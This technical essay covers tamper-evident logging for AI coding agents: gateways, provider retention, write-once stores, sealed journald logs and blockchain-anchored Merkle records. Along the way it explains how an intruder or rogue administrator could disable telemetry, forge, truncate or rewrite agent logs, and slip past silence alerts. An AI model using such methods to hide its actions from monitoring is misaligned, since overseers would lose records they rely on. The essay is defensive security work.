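Qin and colleagues recommend a strict gateway that would record every request and reply in an append-only log before passing it on, including each fragment of a streamed reply. If the recording failed, the gateway would stop forwarding. This guarantees a record of every exchange that passes through, but a full disk on the log server could stop every programmer's agent. A firm could reduce that risk with a second log server. It could also let low-risk work continue during a fault and accept a gap in the log.

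The gateway cannot record a programmer's use of a model that runs on the laptop or of a personal account with another service. For commands, it receives only the model's request to run one and the result the laptop later sends back. An attacker with administrator access to the laptop could run a different command and return a false result, which the gateway would record.

In the password leak, the gateway log could show that the model's output included a request to upload the file, and perhaps that an instruction planted on a web page prompted the request. If ordinary malware took the file during the session, the gateway log would contain nothing about the theft, which would also be useful evidence, provided the agent could not have reached another model.

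### The provider's copy

Anthropic has to receive the prompts to answer them. How long it keeps them depends on the model, the contract and the account the programmer used.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about how long it keeps business customers' data by default. Its guide to Claude Code's data gives a standard period of 30 days. The more recent *API and data retention* says that conversations are not kept by default, but that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards require 30-day retention. A firm that relies on the provider's copy should get the retention period confirmed in writing. On consumer plans, the period is 30 days, or five years for users who let Anthropic train models on their data. For sessions through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, Anthropic leaves retention to the settings of the customer's cloud environment, where any retained data stays.

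A copy at the provider helps an investigator only if the customer can retrieve it. Anthropic's Compliance API lets a firm's security staff download records of how employees use Claude. In August 2026 Anthropic extended it to sessions that run on employees' own machines (*Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*). Each record combines prompts, replies and tool activity with a verified user ID and email address. The default retention period is six years, so in the example the firm could still read the session long after the laptop had deleted its file.

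The service has several gaps:

- It is in beta for customers on the Claude Enterprise plan, and it leaves out Claude Code on the web, Claude Code through Anthropic's developer platform, and sessions through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.
- By default, it returns only the first 10,000 bytes of each tool input. Anthropic lets an investigator ask for up to about one megabyte, but somebody who does not know about the limit may take a shortened command for the whole one.
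- Records of this kind can omit the model's reasoning and the definitions of its tools, as Qin and colleagues warn.
- It may not help with the past. The version for Anthropic's developer platform starts recording when the customer enables it and does not add earlier events, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Launches Compliance API for Auditing Claude Platform Activity* (2026).

The service also takes less work than telemetry. Anthropic notes that it hosts the session records, whereas a firm that exports telemetry has to run the receiving server and the storage. In return, the firm gains custody of the telemetry, so it can keep the data for as long as it likes and read it without Anthropic's cooperation.

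Some firms have prioritized confidentiality and signed a zero-retention contract. Anthropic then does not store prompts or replies after it returns an answer, and the Compliance API does not capture local sessions. These firms therefore lose the record that an intruder on the laptop would find hardest to reach. A firm that wants zero retention can still keep its own copy through a gateway or telemetry, and should do so from the start because it cannot request one from the provider later.

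Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep a session's contents for up to two years if its systems flag the session for a possible breach of its rules. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that check for misuse, according to Anthropic's *I need to be HIPAA compliant, can I use Claude?* A firm cannot rely on these exceptions when planning an investigation, because its incident may never trigger a flag.

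According to Anthropic's *Zero data retention*, the contract also does not cover a programmer who signs in with a personal account or another organisation's key, even on a company laptop. The company's code would then be subject to somebody else's retention terms, and the company would probably have no access to the record. Managed settings can require programmers to sign in to the company's own organisation.

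An intruder with full control of the laptop cannot rewrite what Anthropic has already stored, although the false results described above would also enter this copy. The customer's own administrators cannot rewrite it either, which is useful when one of them is the suspect. Anthropic, as the operator, could alter a record.

### The services the agent contacted

Only the receiving service can confirm that a request arrived. The code host in the example would have an entry for the repaired code, and the issue tracker would have one for the ticket. The company's firewall might have logged the connection to the outside address, with the time and the amount of data. An intruder on the laptop cannot alter these entries but can create misleading ones with the programmer's credentials.

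In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security company LevelBlue describes investigations of employees who used AI tools without approval. She says firewall logs of connections to AI services are often the clearest evidence of what left the company and when, but they are likely to disappear first and are frequently missing by the time her team arrives. She gives no figures. A firewall log would be one of the few independent records of the stolen passwords, so three weeks might already be too long.

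Services also can't easily distinguish the agent from the programmer when both use the same credentials. An investigator can compare timestamps, but the programmer may have been typing commands while the agent was working.

Tracing offers a better link. Claude Code gives each command an identifier for the tool call that started it, and includes an identifier in web requests to MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools through a common standard. If a service writes that identifier in its own log, an investigator can match the entry to the exact step in the session. The firm has to prepare for this because tracing is off by default, many commands ignore the identifier, and Claude Code sends identifiers through a custom gateway only if an extra setting is on.

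### Keeping the records out of the attacker's reach

Moving a log to another server gives little protection if the same people control both servers or the same passwords open them. Separated storage puts the servers under different people, with different passwords, and a firm can build it in steps.

The firm begins by creating a separate account for the log store, whose administrators should not also manage the laptops, the agent's settings or the gateway. They also need a sign-in separate from the company's identity system. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over that system could reset their passwords and reach the logs.

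The sending machines' credentials should let them add log entries but not read or delete any. In some storage systems, permission to add a file also lets the sender overwrite an existing file with the same name, so the store has to reject duplicate names or keep every earlier version. If the machines could read entries, one stolen laptop could expose the whole company's prompts.

It is better if laptops hold no credential for the log store. They can instead send events to a collector, a server that checks each sender and is the only one allowed to write to the store. In an example from Anthropic, the managed settings contain a single token for sending telemetry. If every laptop has the same token, anyone who copies it can send fake events in any employee's name. Claude Code also supports a separate certificate for each machine, and short-lived tokens that it renews every 29 minutes by default.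 The collector can then compare the name in an event with the machine that sent it.

The log store should be write-once. Products differ in how strictly they prevent entries from being changed or deleted. Amazon's S3 storage service has one mode in which specially authorised users can lift the lock, and another in which nobody can, including the account owner. Even with the stricter lock, closing the account eventually destroys the data, so only somebody outside the team that runs the agents should be able to close it.

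Under a strict lock, a firm cannot remove a password or an employee's personal details that entered the log by mistake, and it has to pay to store any junk data an attacker sends. It therefore makes sense to try a short lock period first. The final period should be longer than a break-in could go unnoticed, because a 30-day lock would protect the records in the example for only nine more days after the discovery.

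Cryptographic methods let a reader detect an altered entry, whereas these measures prevent anyone who doesn't control the store from altering one. They don't help with entries that never arrive, so the firm also needs an alert for when a log stream stops.

A simple timer for detecting missing logs works poorly for coding agents because programmers go home, take holidays and spend days in meetings. A status indicator for the whole system can miss a single machine. In *Claude Code*, the security company Panther tells customers to check that their Claude Code log source shows as "Healthy", but a source that combines 500 laptops could presumably look healthy while one of them sends nothing.

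Comparing the gateway's session log with the telemetry store is more reliable. If the gateway logged 212 sessions yesterday and the telemetry store received events from only 209, somebody should check the laptops that ran the other three, whatever the hour. The comparison also catches an intruder who stops the telemetry but keeps using the agent. It misses one who stops using the agent too, but then there is no agent activity to record.

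### Turning logging off at the source

An administrator who controls the agent's settings can avoid all of this protection by stopping the agent software from creating log entries. The store keeps existing entries safe, but it can't preserve entries that were never created. The administrator might be an intruder with a stolen account, or an employee who wants an hour without records.

A silence alert would fire if someone turned off all telemetry, but not if they turned off only the setting that adds commands, because events would still arrive at the usual rate with the command field empty. The firm should therefore also check the content of the stream, for example by measuring the share of shell events that include a command. If that share suddenly falls from nearly all to none, somebody has changed a setting or an update has changed the software.

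Changes to the settings need their own record in the separate store. The firm can also require a second person to approve each change. Even so, an administrator of one laptop can replace the agent software with a version that ignores the settings. The gateway and the provider would still record that laptop's exchanges with the model, as long as it used the company's account.

The provider's copy is hard for a rogue administrator to turn off quickly. Only Anthropic's staff can enable zero retention; customers cannot do so from their own settings. An administrator can shorten how long Anthropic keeps session transcripts, but Anthropic's *Visibility* sets a minimum of 30 days. Cutting the period from six years to 30 days could destroy much of the history, but a firm that noticed within the month could still retrieve the latest sessions. Anthropic also keeps an activity feed, a separate list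 of account events, for six years whatever the administrator chooses.

Kramer recommends sending such provider feeds to the firm's own security monitoring, which gives the firm a view of the agents that does not depend on the laptop. Downloading the feeds daily to separate storage also protects the firm if the provider later changes its retention period.

Events can also go missing without a hostile administrator. In 2025, security researchers disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's files, could use a file without leaving the expected entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault. Neither write-once storage nor a silence alert would have revealed the gap, because the log was missing entries but had not been tampered with. If the file store kept its own record of the same access, comparing it with the audit log might have exposed the omission.

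The customer can make similar mistakes. Wityak told Help Net Security that some companies spend three days looking for a log and then report that they never stored it. Others believed they were logging certain events but were not.

A firm can find many such gaps with a rehearsal. An employee runs a short session with known steps, such as reading a marked file, running a harmless command and opening a ticket, and a colleague looks for each step in all five records. Anthropic suggests a small version of this test for new installations, in which someone submits a prompt and checks that the event arrives. Repeating the full rehearsal after every update to the agent would take perhaps an hour, and the firm would know from which date it could trust the record of those actions.

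## Sealed logs on the host: from Schneier and Kelsey to the systemd journal

A separate log store protects only the entries that have reached it. Sealing protects entries that are still on the machine, such as those on an offline laptop. The logging software calculates a code for each entry or batch with a secret key that it then destroys. An intruder who arrives later can still change the entries but cannot produce codes that match the changes. Sealing needs no extra hardware and no permanent connection, and most Linux distributions already include a version of it.

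### A chain that anyone can recompute

Sealing extends the hash chain. A hash function, written H below, turns any text into a short digest. Changing the text changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from a digest to the text. Suppose a coding agent's log has three entries, e₁ to e₃, and each digest after the first also covers the one before it:

- 9:52, the agent reads a web page: d₁ = H(e₁)
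- 10:03, the agent runs a script that it downloaded: d₂ = H(d₁, e₂)
- 10:05, the agent uploads a file: d₃ = H(d₂, e₃)

If somebody changes the second entry to "runs the tests" and leaves the digests alone, a checker that recalculates d₂ will get a different value. But an attacker who can write to the file can store a new d₂ for the false entry and calculate a new d₃ from it, and the chain will verify again. H is public, so this requires no secret. Rebuilding even a log with a million entries would probably take only seconds.

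Only someone who had kept the original d₃ would notice. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a security design for robots controlled by language models, therefore signs its latest digest from time to time or stores it with a separate service. *Agent Flight Recorder* takes this approach further.

A secret key also makes the chain harder to rebuild. The software replaces each plain digest with a message authentication code (MAC), which nobody can calculate without the key. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening the genetic designs of AI agents, supports such a key, but according to its documentation, the key exposes only an attacker who can write to the log store and does not hold the key. An attacker with administrator access to an endpoint can usually get the key, because the logging software needs it for the next entry and so must keep it in a file or in memory on that machine. If the key never changes,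 an attacker who copies it can rewrite the log from its first entry.

### A new key for every entry

Schneier and Kelsey solved this problem by replacing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, A₀. To write entry number j, with data Dⱼ and type Wⱼ, the logging machine takes five steps:

1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret: Kⱼ = H("Encryption Key", Wⱼ, Aⱼ).
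2. It encrypts Dⱼ with Kⱼ, which gives the ciphertext Cⱼ.
3. It adds a link to a hash chain: Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ, Wⱼ).
4. It authenticates that link, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), and stores Wⱼ, Cⱼ, Yⱼ and Zⱼ as the log entry.
5. It calculates the next secret, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ and Kⱼ.

An attacker who breaks in after entry 3 finds only A₄. To change entry 2 convincingly, the attacker would need new codes under A₂ and A₃, and getting A₃ from A₄ would mean reversing H. The trusted machine hashes A₀ three times to get A₃ and checks Z₃. Because Y₃ depends on every earlier link, checking Z₃ covers the whole chain up to that point. An attacker who breaks in during the small gap between steps 4 and 5 finds Aⱼ and can rewrite the entry just written.

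The cryptographers Bellare and Yee had named the underlying property forward integrity in a 1997 report. A log has forward integrity if an attacker who steals the machine's keys cannot use them to forge entries from before the theft. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey says that at least two other people had apparently developed the evolving-key idea independently.

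Encryption keeps old entries confidential in the same way. Each encryption key Kⱼ depends on an erased secret, so the intruder cannot read what the machine logged before the break-in. The trusted machine can give an investigator the keys to decrypt chosen entries without letting the investigator alter them. This would suit agent logs, but a coding agent needs a readable log to resume a session. The sealed log would therefore have to be a second copy, and the readable session file would still expose any passwords in it.

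Anyone who holds A₀, including the trusted machine, can calculate every later key and forge the entire log, so the scheme offers no protection against a dishonest operator. Digital signatures can remove this weakness. The logging machine signs entries with a private key that changes over time, and a checker with the public key can verify entries but not create them. Kelsey credits Jason Holt with this extension and considers it far more practical.

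### A break-in at 10:07

Some systems change the key at fixed times instead of after every entry. Suppose the laptop in the example changes its key every 15 minutes and seals each interval's entries when the interval ends. An intruder gains administrator control at 10:07, finds the key for 10:00 to 10:15, and can compute all later keys from it.

| Entry | Its key at 10:07 | Can the intruder forge it? | Can the intruder delete it unnoticed? |
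|---|---|---|---|
| 9:40, the session starts | Erased at 9:45 | No | No, if the checker requires a seal for every interval |
| 9:52, the agent reads a web page | Erased at 10:00 | No | No, on the same condition |
| 10:03, the agent runs a script | Still on the machine | Yes | Yes |
| 10:05, the agent uploads a file | Still on the machine | Yes | Yes |
| Anything after 10:07 | On the machine, or derivable from the current key | Yes | Yes |

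Sealing would reveal the deletion of the first two entries but could not prevent it.

In this example, an investigator can still trust the 9:52 entry, which may help explain the attack by identifying the web page with the planted instruction. If the agent had read that page at 10:01, the intruder could have removed the entry from the log. The minutes before a takeover often show how it happened, and a break-in at a random moment leaves the entries from the last 7.5 minutes unprotected on average.

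A shorter interval reduces the loss, and a new key for every entry nearly eliminates it. But fixed intervals bind each key to a period of clock time, which lets an investigator verify one part of the log alone, according to Dörre and Ottenhues in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* (2025). Without that link, the investigator has to start from the first entry, because an attacker could write entries with old dates and seal them with a new key.

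Even per-entry sealing can come too late if messages wait in a queue before the logging software handles them. Dörre and Ottenhues describe work by Paccagnella and colleagues that separates sealing from the rest of the processing, so a machine can seal each message promptly without slowing down too much. HardLog and OmniLog, research systems that rely on protected hardware, move entries out of the attacker's reach within milliseconds.

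To use the table, the investigator must also know when the break-in happened. A successful attacker may leave no record of it. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder could instead log a fake attack several hours after the real one. If the laptop's log showed a break-in at 14:00, an investigator might trust everything sealed before then, including nearly four hours of entries that the intruder controlled. To date the real break-in, the investigator would need another source, such as a gateway or firewall log.

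Dörre and Ottenhues's proof assumes that old keys are securely deleted, which they note is not easy to guarantee. Agents often run in virtual machines, and a full snapshot of the machine taken at 9:50 would preserve the key for 9:45 to 10:00. An intruder who could read that snapshot could forge the 9:52 entry and all later ones. A firm that relies on sealing should therefore protect its snapshots and memory dumps as carefully as its keys.

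### Cutting off the end of a log

An attacker who cannot rewrite old entries may still be able to delete the latest ones. If the attacker deletes the second and third entries of the simple hash chain, the first is still a valid chain. *BioFirewall*'s documentation points out that this is true of any chain cut short, so a checker needs to know the expected number of entries as well as the latest digest.

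Evolving keys make truncation harder to hide because the intruder cannot add valid entries to the shortened log. Suppose the intruder has cut a log back to entry 1 and holds A₄. The next entry would have to be number 2 and carry a code made with A₂, which the laptop has erased. The trusted machine can discover the truncation the next time it communicates with the laptop. But an investigator who receives only a copy of an unfinished log may think the laptop had nothing to record after 9:52.

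Schneier and Kelsey deal with this by formally opening and closing each log. At the start, the machine sends A₀ to the trusted machine, so an intruder cannot later pretend that the log never existed. At the end, the machine writes a closing record and erases the final key. An intruder who takes over the machine afterwards cannot shorten the log convincingly, because the shorter version would need its own closing record.

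This would work well for coding agents if each session had its own log. An intruder who took over the laptop at 14:00 could not convincingly alter or shorten the log of a session that had closed at noon. A long-running agent would benefit less, since its log might stay open for weeks.

Ma and Tsudik (2008), in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, identify problems with depending on a trusted server and propose to combine all the authentication codes into one. In the version of this method that uses MACs, the machine keeps a running total:

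Uⱼ = H(Uⱼ₋₁, MAC(Aⱼ, eⱼ))

After each entry, the machine erases the previous total, the individual code and the old key. To cut a three-entry log back to one entry, an intruder would need U₁, the total after the first entry. The machine no longer has U₁, and the intruder can't derive it from U₃ or recalculate it without the erased key A₁. The method also saves space, because the whole log needs only one code.

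This design has a serious drawback for investigators. If a disk error damages one entry, the total no longer matches and the checker cannot tell which entry is at fault, so an investigator would have to treat an accident and a forgery alike. Ma and Tsudik also offer a version with signatures that anyone can verify. The security of the MAC version remained unproven for years, according to a 2019 paper by Hirose and Shikata listed on the research portal CPS-VO. The paper proves that a slight variant is secure under standard assumptions.

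Another way to expose truncation is to record the log's length. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents LoopHarness, a defence for agents that work through many tasks without supervision. It keeps the agent's long-term memory in a chain of MACs and makes periodic checkpoints that authenticate the chain and its length. If an attacker shortens the memory, it no longer matches the checkpoint. The attacker could presumably restore an older checkpoint along with the shorter memory, unless the checker knew that a newer one existed. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot forge MACs under the system's key, so their design does not cover an intruder who has stolen that key.

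### Sealing in the systemd journal

Most Linux distributions use systemd to start and supervise their services, and its component journald collects log messages. In 2012 journald gained an optional feature called Forward Secure Sealing, which an administrator turns on by generating keys. The host keeps the current sealing key, and the administrator stores a verification key on another machine. Journald seals the log every 15 minutes by default and then moves to the next key.

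Marson and Poettering designed the key generator, which lets the verifier jump directly to the key for any interval. A year has about 35,000 intervals at four an hour, so this saves work when somebody needs to check a few hours of old logs. The logging machine cannot use the shortcut to recover earlier keys, because only the verification key contains the necessary secret.

Ghaf, an open-source platform that runs software in separate virtual machines, uses the feature. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* explains that an attacker with administrator rights can otherwise change or delete entries without detection. According to the same document, the host and each virtual machine have their own keys, so an intruder who steals one machine's key cannot forge entries for the others. By default, Ghaf also verifies the logs whenever the system starts.

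A check on the same machine can reveal accidental damage, but an intruder with full control could make it report success. Storing the verification key there would be worse, because anyone who copied it could calculate every past sealing key. Ghaf also requires that administrators be able to export the logs and verify them on a separate system, which is safer.

Journald does not protect an agent's session file that stays in the user's home directory. The agent software, or a separate program, would have to send the same events to the journal. This would help even before a full break-in, because the journal and its sealing key belong to the system, not the user. An outsider steering the agent could still make it add false messages, but not remove earlier ones. Sealing does not encrypt the journal, so the firm would need to limit who can read it.

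The other widely available implementation, in the logging program syslog-ng, encrypts each entry under its own key and immediately discards the key. Its manual, *SECURE-LOGGING(7)*, says that an attacker cannot tamper with log records undetected. This is not true of records written after a takeover, because the attacker then has the current key.

### Eleven years of missing checks

Dörre and Ottenhues found that journald's sealing had contained three flaws since 2012. All three let an intruder change what an investigator would see while the verification tool reported no problem.

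- The tool checked that nobody had used an old key to seal newer entries, but not that nobody had used a new key to seal older ones. An intruder could therefore rewrite any part of the past with the current key. In the 10:07 example, even the 9:40 entry would have been open to forgery.
- Journald wrote no seal for an interval without messages. The tool had to accept gaps, so an intruder could sometimes cut off the end of the sealed log and make the missing time look quiet.
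- Journald keeps indexes so that users can quickly display the messages of one service. The seals do not cover these indexes, and the tool checked them incompletely. An intruder could hide entries from a filtered view even though they were still in the file.

The first flaw defeated the purpose of sealing, although the cryptography was sound. Marson and Poettering had designed a key generator that prevented an intruder from recovering old keys, but the verification tool did not check that each entry was sealed with the right key.

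Dörre and Ottenhues define security as a game to find out what a complete check would need. The attacker chooses the messages that the machine logs, breaks in at a time of their choice and gets all the current keys. The attacker then submits an altered log, and wins if the log passes verification and its messages differ from the originals in intervals that ended before the break-in. Under the old verification rules, the attacker could win without breaking the cryptography.

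Their corrected design adds two rules. Every entry's time must fall within the interval of the key that sealed it, and every interval must have a final seal, even if nothing happened in it. They prove that an attacker could then succeed only by forging a code without its key, which should be practically impossible. The rules also deal with truncation. If the intruder removes the last entries of the most recent completed interval, its final seal disappears too, and the key needed to replace it no longer exists. Entries from the interval in which the break-in occurs remain unprotected.

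By their own account, the researchers contacted systemd's security team on 18 January 2023. The team replied on 7 February that it was investigating, but after some discussion it stopped responding on 20 March without acknowledging a vulnerability. Dörre and Ottenhues published their findings on 7 June in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. The public vulnerability records were then labelled "disputed". The researchers say they asked why and got no answer.

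Dörre and Ottenhues submitted fixes in August, and the systemd developers accepted two of them that autumn. Version 255, released on 6 December 2023, contains both. The researchers infer that the developers at least considered the changes beneficial.

The disagreement may partly be about what sealing was meant to guarantee. Journald's documentation said only that sealing may protect log files "from unnoticed alteration". A developer could argue that this doesn't cover truncating a log, but it is hard to argue that it doesn't cover rewriting an entry that then passes verification. The researchers therefore have the better case on the first flaw, regardless of how the vulnerability records are labelled.

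Some weaknesses remained after the fixes:

- Journald adds an extra seal when it stops, for instance during a restart, without changing the key. If it stopped during the last completed interval before a break-in, an intruder could still remove the messages that followed the restart in that interval.
- The two accepted changes do not fix the problem with filtered views. Dörre and Ottenhues published a separate patch for it. An investigator can reduce the risk by displaying the whole log and searching the output with another program.
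- A long log may span several files, and Dörre and Ottenhues say that its completeness across those files needs further study.

A firm that uses sealing should update both the machines that write logs and the machine that verifies them. A newer verifier can detect old entries sealed with the wrong key, but it cannot add the seals that an older version of journald never wrote for intervals without entries.

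### A test with 500 altered logs

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a sealed log for a different kind of record. In this design, software stops an AI agent when its behaviour has drifted too far, and a named person decides whether it may continue. That person signs the decision together with a summary of the evidence, and the system adds the signed block to a log. Each entry gets a code:

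HMAC(K, entry number, signed block, previous code)

HMAC is a common type of MAC. This scheme uses the same secret key, K, for every entry, so it is a keyed hash chain without the evolving keys of journald or of Schneier and Kelsey's design.

Fernandez made logs of ten entries and altered them in five ways, 100 times each:

- changing a value in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
- swapping the first two entries
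- replacing an entry's code with random characters
- forging the first entry's code and copying the forged value into the second entry, so that the two still appeared to match

The checker detected all 500 alterations, which is evidence that it compares the codes, the entry numbers and the links. Journald's verification tool skipped an important comparison for eleven years, which shows why such a test is worth running.

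The 500 tests are closer to five successful tests than to 500 independent ones, because repeating the same alteration 100 times mostly tests the same few lines of code again. A correct checker rejects a changed entry unless the attacker guesses a 256-bit code, which is extremely unlikely.

The attacker in these tests did not know K. This attacker could be a colleague with write access to a shared log folder, but not an intruder with full control of the machine that writes the log. Fernandez does not say where the system stores K. If the logging program keeps it on that machine, the intruder can copy it, change any entry and recalculate all the codes that follow, and the checker would find no error in the chain.

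The signed blocks would still offer some protection. The signing key belongs to the person who made the decision, so an intruder with K cannot change "deny" to "resume" without invalidating the signature. Each block also contains a digest of the agent's trace up to that point, so a trace altered afterwards would no longer match. But the intruder could remove a decision, renumber the remaining entries and rebuild the chain. The compromised machine also prepares the evidence for the next decision, so it could give the person a false summary to sign.

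None of the five alterations removed entries from the end of the log. If an attacker deleted the last three entries, the other seven would still have correct numbers, codes and links. To detect the deletion, the checker would need the original count of ten from another source. An intruder could delete those entries without K, so even the attacker in Fernandez's tests might have succeeded.

A more demanding test would give the attacker K after the seventh entry and let the program write three more. The attacker should be able to alter the chain from the first entry onwards if the key is fixed. If the key instead changes after every entry, the first seven should resist forgery, and the test could measure whether the checker detects their deletion.

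## Agent Flight Recorder: lodging proof of the log with outside parties

To anchor a log, the logging machine periodically sends the log's current digest and length to a party that an intruder does not control. The log itself can stay where it is. If the intruder then deletes three of the log's ten entries, a checker will notice, because the intruder cannot change the length that the outside party holds.

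*BioFirewall*, the screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges that without an anchor, its hash chain can expose accidental damage or tampering by ordinary users, but not a rewrite by anyone who controls both the log and the program that checks it. In the released version, the same administrator controls both. Detecting such a rewrite requires publishing the latest digest elsewhere, for example in an append-only store that a second party runs. The software can connect to such a store, but the developers do not operate one, so each organisation has to find its own.

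*Agent Flight Recorder*, published in September 2026, describes a logging system that groups an agent's actions into batches, reduces each batch to a 32-byte digest and publishes the digest on a public blockchain. A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it.

### Eight entries, one digest

The recorder calculates each batch's digest with a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

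```
                  root
             /            \
         abcd              efgh
        /    \            /    \
      ab      cd        ef      gh
     /  \    /  \      /  \    /  \
    a    b  c    d    e    f  g    h
    |    |  |    |    |    |  |    |
    1    2  3    4    5    6  7    8
```

The letters a to h are the digests of entries 1 to 8. Each digest above them is computed from the two below it, so ab = H(a, b), abcd = H(ab, cd) and root = H(abcd, efgh).

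Suppose entry 3 records that the agent ran a downloaded script, and an investigator already has a trusted copy of the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the log, the firm supplies the entry and three digests: d, ab and efgh. The investigator then checks this inclusion proof in four steps:

1. Hash entry 3 to get c.
2. Hash c with d to get cd.
3. Hash ab with cd to get abcd.
4. Hash abcd with efgh, and compare the result with the root.

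If somebody has changed entry 3, the investigator will get a different c and a different root. The investigator does not need to see the other seven entries.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one digest to the proof. With a million entries, the proof needs 20 digests, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per digest. In a plain hash chain, proving the first of a million entries could take a digest for every later one, or about 32 MB.

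A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had six entries, which was H(abcd, ef). The log now has eight, and the firm supplies abcd, ef and gh. The auditor hashes abcd with ef and checks the result against the old root, then hashes ef with gh to get efgh, hashes abcd with efgh, and checks that result against the new root. If both match, the first six entries have not changed, because the same abcd and ef produce both roots. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most 21 digests.

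Both proofs came into wide use through Certificate Transparency. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website, but an authority may issue one to an impostor by mistake. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies public, append-only logs of these certificates. A site's owner can search the logs for certificates that nobody at the site requested, though the logs do not prevent false certificates from being issued. *What Makes a Log Transparent?* (Lavagnino, 2026) lists software updates and the distribution of encryption keys as other uses. A firm cannot publish its agents' traces in the same way, so it publishes only digests.

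### What an outside copy exposes

Suppose an agent's log has 5,000 entries at noon, and an outside party receives the root and the count. A minute later, an intruder takes full control of the machine and has four ways to hide earlier entries:

- Cut the log to 4,900 entries. The count exposes this immediately.
- Cut it to 4,900 and add 200 harmless inventions. The new total of 5,100 looks plausible, but no consistency proof can connect the new log to the noon root.
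- Replace the whole log with a new one that has fresh keys and valid codes throughout. The first 5,000 entries will not produce the noon root.
- Delete everything. The outside copy still shows that a log of 5,000 entries existed.

The count also matters because the recorder in *Agent Flight Recorder* fills an incomplete tree by repeating its last entry, so a batch of seven entries has the same root as a batch of eight whose last two are identical. The sequence number in each entry would expose the repetition. The recorder publishes a batch number rather than a count, but a checker who knows the batch size can work out the count.

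### What the recorder keeps and publishes

The recorder stores eight kinds of information about each action:

- the tool call that the model proposed
- the policy checks that ran, with their verdicts
- any human approval, including the text the person saw
- the exact command or request that ran
- the result
- the documents and earlier results the agent had used, with their digests
- the versions of the agent and its tools
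- the agent that delegated the task, if any, and the authority it passed on

The recorder leaves out the model's written reasoning, which Ezell and colleagues wanted to keep. Its designers object that this reasoning varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. An investigator would therefore see which documents the agent had read before it ran the script, but not how it explained the decision.

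The same event can produce different digests if two programs write its fields in different orders. The recorder avoids this by converting every event to a binary format with one permitted order. It then encrypts the full content and stores it separately from a short record. The short record holds the sequence number, time, tool name, content digest and a link to the previous record. Only the short records go into the Merkle tree.

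In the main tests, a batch closed after 100 events. The recorder combines the batch's Merkle root, Mₜ, with the digest it published for the previous batch:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

For each batch, the blockchain stores the digest Rₜ along with a pointer to the previous digest, the batch number, the sender's address and the time. If somebody deletes a whole batch, the next one will no longer match the one before it.

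Encryption lets the firm reveal a few events without revealing the rest. The recorder derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each event from the batch key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys, which unlock nothing else. If a court orders the firm to hand over a batch key, however, whoever receives it can read every event in that batch.

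### Delay, cost and detection

The researchers built the recorder in about 1,500 lines of Python and ran it with up to 10,000 simulated events. They added one layer at a time to measure what each cost:

| Configuration | Median time per event | 99th percentile | Storage per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 20.3 microseconds | 31 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Detailed fields in binary format | 6.0 microseconds | 10 microseconds | 476 bytes |
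| With a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 77 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| With Merkle batches | 48.8 microseconds | 4.1 milliseconds | 512 bytes |
| With signing for the blockchain | 47.6 microseconds | 30 milliseconds | 512 bytes |

The paper reports that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but these totals include the plain log. The increases over the plain log are about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Either delay is tiny compared with the time a model takes to answer. The recorder takes the 30 milliseconds to close a batch and sign a transaction, not counting the time the network needs to accept it. On 38 events from real runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the full system added a median of about 14 microseconds.

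To estimate the cost, the team published 100 digests on a test network and measured the computing work the network would charge for. At assumed prices, publishing one digest would cost about $6.89 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and about a fifth of a cent on a cheaper network built on top of it. For 100,000 events in batches of 100, the total would be $6,885 on Ethereum or $2.30 on the cheaper network.

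The team also edited, deleted and reordered events at ten positions in a 10,000-event log. The hash chain alone caught every reordering and all the edits and deletions except those of the final event, which no later event linked to. Adding the Merkle tree caught these too. In another test, the team created a false version of the log that matched the original only up to a certain point. Both versions were valid on their own, and only the published digests exposed the false one. None of the tests raised a false alarm.

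The Merkle tree's perfect score without anchoring depends on a weak attacker who changes an event but leaves the stored tree alone. An administrator-level attacker could rebuild the tree as easily as the chain. The 10,000 events also divide evenly into batches of 100, so the last event was already in a closed batch. In a real incident, some events would probably still be waiting for their batch to close when the intruder got in.

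The detailed fields helped with a different task, finding the policy check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured fields returned only the right one. This benefit doesn't depend on cryptography, so a firm could adopt the fields without anchoring anything.

### How often to anchor

The number of exposed entries is at most the logging rate multiplied by the time between anchors. An agent that logs 50 events a minute, with an anchor every five minutes, has up to 250 exposed entries, or about 125 on average. An intruder who takes over just before the next anchor can rewrite all 250, and the next digest will then match the false versions.

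Anchoring every minute would reduce the maximum to 50. The effect on cost depends on the outside party. At the prices in *Agent Flight Recorder*, publishing a digest every five minutes, or 288 a day, would cost about $0.66 a day on the cheaper network and almost $2,000 a day on Ethereum. A firm with many agents can avoid paying this for each one by combining their roots in another Merkle tree and publishing a single digest.

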